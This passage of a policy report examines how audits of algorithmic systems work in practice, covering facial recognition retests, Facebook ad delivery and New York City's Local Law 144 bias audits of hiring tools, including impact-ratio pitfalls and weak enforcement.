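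Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), examined what publicly naming the companies had achieved. They retested the named companies' products and also tested products from companies that the first audit had not named. Birhane and colleagues credit *Gender Shades* with "meaningful improvements to deployed systems." But Raji and Buolamwini found racial and gender bias in another product, Amazon's Rekognition.

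Repeating a test is a good way to find out whether a product has improved on it, but it is harder to tell why. The companies might have upgraded their software anyway, and those not named in the first audit had no earlier results to show how quickly their products were changing. With so few companies, publicity is a plausible but unproven cause of the improvement.

A company that has read the first audit also knows what the second is likely to measure. It could fix gender classification for darker-skinned women without reducing age-related errors or errors in matching faces to names. Repeating a published test rewards companies for doing well on that test, so auditors need to add new tests as well as repeat the old ones.

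Companies can use an outsider's test for their own publicity. The facial recognition company Clearview AI cited a method that the American Civil Liberties Union had used when it claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups". Raji and colleagues point out that accuracy did not address the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had collected its images of faces.

Frequent testing by an independent body can still miss a large problem for years. The US standards institute, NIST, is a public body with no need to please vendors, and it regularly tested face recognition software from many of them. But Raji and colleagues say it did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, after outside researchers had shown in *Gender Shades* why those differences mattered. NIST then found that the software could misidentify Asian and African American faces up to 100 times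 as often as those of white men.

### Facebook advertising

Outside researchers and journalists have examined Facebook's advertising several times since they began reporting discrimination in 2016. Facebook agreed to make changes in a 2019 settlement, but later tests found that it was still delivering job and housing advertisements in a discriminatory way.

Discrimination can enter at two points, which makes a promised fix hard to judge. The advertiser chooses an audience, and Facebook's software then decides which members of that audience see the advertisement. Suppose a trucking company opens its job advertisement to everyone, but the software predicts that men are more likely to click on it and shows it mostly to them. Restricting the advertiser's choices would not prevent this, and an auditor who checked only those choices would report that the problem had been fixed. A useful follow-up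 audit has to check who saw the advertisement.

Auditing Facebook from outside is difficult. The Markup's Citizen Browser project used data donated by Facebook users, so it didn't need Facebook's permission. Such projects depend on volunteers and on the foundations and private donors that pay for much of this journalism.

Outsiders also can't force a company to change. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that accountability requires somebody who can demand information, discuss it and impose a sanction. In Facebook's case, the US Justice Department had some of that power. Its 2022 settlement required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements, and the consulting firm Guidehouse served as the "independent third-party reviewer". Birhane and colleagues count the settlement among the government actions that journalists' audits directly inspired.

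### What makes an audit effective

Birhane and colleagues surveyed audits inside and outside academia in the broadest attempt to compare what came of them. They conclude that timing and the type of auditor are not the main determinants of an audit's impact.

However, they use "timing" to mean whether an audit happens before, during or after deployment. They did not compare single audits with repeated ones, so we can't tell from their conclusion whether frequency matters.

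They put more weight on the auditor's relationships with the company, the people affected and others with power over the outcome. They also think an audit's target, the harms it investigates and its goals usually matter more than the details of how the auditor carries it out. Specific audits tend to do better, because a named company facing a clear demand finds it harder to respond vaguely. They cite *Gender Shades* as a successful specific audit, and ORCAA's audit of HireVue as an audit that critics found too general to support any particular demand. But an audit can be too narrow and miss the wider causes of a problem.

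Academic audits often go no further than measurement. Among the abstracts of papers auditing products, models or algorithms, 32.5% mentioned some form of "bias" but only 14% mentioned "accountability". Journalists had the most impact of the groups surveyed. Their work helped end the use of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favored rich, urban patients. Civil society groups and campaigning lawyers also had clear successes. For example, the non-profit law firm Foxglove helped reverse the algorithmic grading of British school-leaving exams and halt the UK government's use of an algorithm to sort visa applications.

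Almost all of these successes came from external auditors, which seems to conflict with the claim that auditor type is not a main factor. Both can be true if success depends on the freedom to choose a target, publish the findings and campaign for a remedy. External auditors usually have that freedom, while commissioned auditors have it only if their contract allows it, as the pymetrics auditors' contract largely did. On this reading, who hires the auditor still matters a great deal, but mostly because it affects that freedom.

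The evidence for any ranking is limited. Birhane and colleagues judged impact from cases documented in audit reports and news stories, and counted outcomes as modest as media coverage. This method favors journalists, whose work is public, over consultancies, whose clients may fix a problem without disclosing it. Journalists may also pick the systems most likely to cause a scandal. The survey did not attempt a controlled comparison, which would require auditing similar systems in different ways.

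Birhane and colleagues also think that some harms are not suited to audits at all, such as surveillance that makes people afraid to speak or act freely, and the concentration of power in a few corporations. Even if monthly audits showed that a surveillance system identified everyone equally well, people might still have good reason to object to being watched. For such cases, Birhane and colleagues look to moral and rights-based arguments.

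## New York City's yearly bias audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023 after two delays. Employers must renew the audit every year, so researchers might have learned from the law whether repeated audits work better than one-off audits like HireVue's and pymetrics's. But few employers have published an audit, and outsiders can't tell how many were required to.

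### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistical modeling or similar techniques to score, rank or recommend people for a job or promotion. The software must "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which wrote the detailed rules and enforces them, reads this phrase narrowly. A tool falls under the law only if the employer does one of these things with its output:

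- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by a person.

Whether an employer needs an audit depends on how it uses a tool as well as which tool it uses. If two employers buy the same résumé-scoring tool, the one that gives the score more weight than anything else needs an audit, while the one that weighs the score and an interview equally doesn't. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that an applicant could therefore encounter the same product at two companies and be protected by an audit at only one. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, blame industry lobbying for narrowing the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt.

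An employer may use a tool covered by the law only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must be a third-party expert with no financial stake in the employer or the result. The audit fee doesn't count as a stake, so these are commissioned audits. The auditor compares outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The pymetrics audit had left out these combinations. The law doesn't require comparisons by age, disability or religion.

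The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool. *Pramana* (2026), a paper on verifying the claims of AI systems, gives the notice period as ten business days. The employer doesn't have to offer another kind of assessment unless some other law requires one, so a candidate who objects to the tool may be able to avoid it only by not applying. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law doesn't make clear whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant.

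All these duties fall on employers. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, which hold the models and much of the data, but the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere.

### Between one audit and the next

An auditor's main calculation is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's impact ratio is 24/30, or 0.80, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. Suppose the vendor updates the model a month after the audit, and the tool now selects 18% of women but still 30% of men. The ratio falls to 0.60, but the employer's published audit does not expire for another eleven months.

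The law does not seem to require a new audit before the next yearly one is due. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare seven laws and bills that require audits or assessments of AI systems. For New York, they list an audit before first use and another every year. They do not list a reassessment after a substantial modification, which the EU's AI Act requires.

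A yearly audit may not show an employer how its hiring tool performed that year, because the data may be older. Drawing on experience at the audit firm Eticas, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) say in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that the law doesn't specify how recent the data must be or where it must come from. The mix of applicants in some published audits made them suspect that the data was not from New York. They would require data from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city.

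The city's 2023 rules also let an employer rely on an audit of other employers' data if it has never used the tool or if it gave the auditor its own data too. This is reasonable for an employer that has just bought the tool and has no results yet. But a ratio calculated across many employers can look acceptable even when particular jobs have large gaps, as happened with pymetrics's models.

An employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.60 can publish the number and keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to fix their tools. The law's drafters expected publication to push employers to reduce bias, since applicants could avoid unfair employers and companies would want to protect their reputations.

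Other laws still apply, and under federal guidelines a ratio below 0.8 can draw scrutiny from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The guidelines rest on the doctrine of disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages one group without good reason, even if nobody intended it. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) describes the Trump administration as attacking this protection. A federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing the doctrine contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). A low ratio on an employer's website is therefore less likely to lead to federal action than the city law's drafters could have assumed in 2021.

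### Tools that give scores

Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median for the whole sample. This is the same as assuming the employer will select half of its applicants, but many select far fewer.

If a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0, meaning the two groups reach that mark at equal rates. But the top tenth, 200 people, could consist of 150 men and 50 women. An employer that interviews only the top tenth would then select 15% of the men and 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33, and could still publish an audit showing 1.0.

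In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) give a theoretical example in which the impact ratio at the median is 1.0, yet employers using other cutoffs would select two groups at very different rates. Both groups have bell-shaped distributions of scores centered on 50, with standard deviations of 2 and 18. An employer that takes everyone above 60 would select almost nobody from the narrow group and about 29% of the spread-out one. An employer that takes everyone above 40 would select nearly all of the narrow group and about 71% of the spread-out one.

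They then examined data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten scoring models. The company passed anyone who scored at least 50 out of 100. The researchers checked each model for gender and for ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In three of them, at least one group fell below 0.8 at the company's real pass mark but not at the median. This shows that the problem occurs outside invented examples, though three in 20 is not a general error rate.

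Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits. They suggest calculating the ratio at every possible pass mark, then reporting either the average or the share of pass marks at which the ratio is at least 0.8. If the auditor knows what proportion of applicants the employer rejects, the calculation can focus on the pass mark that produces that rejection rate. This would be more useful to an applicant than an average that includes pass marks nobody uses, though an audit covering many employers might need several figures.

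The pass mark can even change which group appears disadvantaged. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. With a pass mark of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. With a pass mark of 4, white applicants passed more often, and with a pass mark of 3, the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, so the reversal may partly be noise.

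An impact ratio also can't show why two groups differ. One group may have more experience, for example. To separate such differences from bias in the model, Gaebler and colleagues made copies of each application that differed only in names, pronouns and similar signs of race and gender. Across eight models, the women's versions received moderately higher ratings than the men's, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions generally received higher ratings than the white ones. This kind of experiment can miss bias that works through other details, such as choice of college, but an auditor could repeat it after every update without waiting for a year of hiring records.

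To test a hiring tool directly, the auditor would have to be able to put test applications through it. Cen and Alur think auditors should always have at least this much access, partly because testing this way is cheap enough to do continually.

### Why a missing audit proves little

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

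These figures can't establish how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool plays too small a part in decisions for the law to apply. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the report where the students didn't find it, sent the notice by email, or commissioned an audit without publishing the results. Only some of these employers would be in breach, and an outsider can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

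Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because an employer with a bad result has good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, or to risk the fine. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and a discrimination case could cost much more. No federal rule protects an employer from being sued over figures it published to comply with the city's law, so an employer that suspects a problem may prefer not to audit its tool at all.

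Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023 and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. They also disagreed about what made an auditor legitimate, and some offered clients much more than the required calculation, such as advice on design or governance. The law requires only a report from auditors, so those who want a client to fix a problem have to persuade the client to do it.

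The interviews are good evidence about the obstacles auditors faced in the first six months, but they can't show whether hiring became fairer. Some of the researchers also belonged to civil society groups that had commented on the city's draft rules, so they had already taken a side. Still, their complaint about data matches what audit firms report and what auditors described in the 2022 survey.

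### The city's enforcement

DCWP relied mainly on complaints. It testified to the City Council that it had not received a significant number of them and was taking an "education-first approach". The shortage of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, since rejected applicants rarely know how much weight a score carried. Local Law 144 also doesn't give applicants a right to sue.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of companies. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 companies and found one compliance problem. State auditors reviewed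 the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA, a website about the city's audits.

Both reviews covered the same companies, so the gap can't be due to one review choosing worse employers. The state auditors found only *potential* breaches, though, and some of those employers may have had a valid reason to consider themselves exempt. Still, the comparison shows that the city was missing cases that deserved a closer look. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI, which carries out bias audits under the law, expects stronger enforcement and would presumably gain business from it.

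DCWP has since become more aggressive overall. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. In November, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised clients to list their automated employment decision tools and prepare for an investigation. Wright and colleagues had written that Local Law 144 gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. It is uncertain how far the department will use its new capacity on hiring tools, because Levine's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions. In an August briefing for employers on AI hiring rules, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still singled out the Comptroller's audit as the development in New York.

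New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees.

Two prominent lawsuits over AI hiring in 2026 rest on laws other than Local Law 144. Mills describes *Mobley v. Workday* as testing whether a vendor can face discrimination claims under state law, and *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* as testing whether scoring applicants makes a vendor subject to the federal rules on consumer reports. If the plaintiffs win, vendors would have legal duties that Local Law 144 doesn't impose.

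### What kind of audit the law tests

Local Law 144 relies on recurring commissioned audits. Employers or their vendors choose and pay the auditors, supply the data and, in practice, decide whether an audit is necessary. The law's poor record therefore shouldn't count against yearly audits by a regulator or by auditors it assigns. The record also isn't a fair test of commissioned audits, because the city enforced the law so weakly. A law with the same auditors but a clear definition, a minimum ratio and regular inspections might do much better.

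The law has also produced less evidence about the effects of repeated audits than a yearly requirement should. With audits from the same employers over several years, researchers could see whether impact ratios improved and whether employers replaced tools that did badly. But the city doesn't collect the reports in one place, and an employer can drop out of the public record by changing how it uses a score. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law is reducing discrimination in hiring or increasing it.

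Local Law 144 has given outsiders more access to bias audits of hiring tools. Before 2023, they had to rely on audits that companies volunteered, sometimes with restrictions like HireVue's. Employers that comply with the law now have to post their audit figures publicly, which allowed Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) to collect and analyze the published audits in *Auditing the Audits*. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but credit it with increasing public information about hiring tools and creating opportunities for auditors.

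The new market is small and concentrated. Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI produced more than half of the published reports, according to AI Audits USA. Audits are also becoming cheaper, since Eticas offers software that automates the calculations for "a fraction of the cost of manual auditing services". Low cost isn't a fault in itself when the task is to divide one selection rate by another, and it could make more frequent audits affordable, though some auditors had feared a market for cheap audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, argues that a purely mathematical view of bias is not enough to prevent discriminatory outcomes.

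The audit's calculations are also useless if the client supplies misleading data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino welcome the law as "an important step" but acknowledge that auditors depend on data from the companies they audit. They propose that regulators fully test a small random sample of audited systems by running the software with its developers and auditors, which resembles the surprise checks in the Gujarat trial. To do this, New York City would often need cooperation from a vendor that has no duties under the law.
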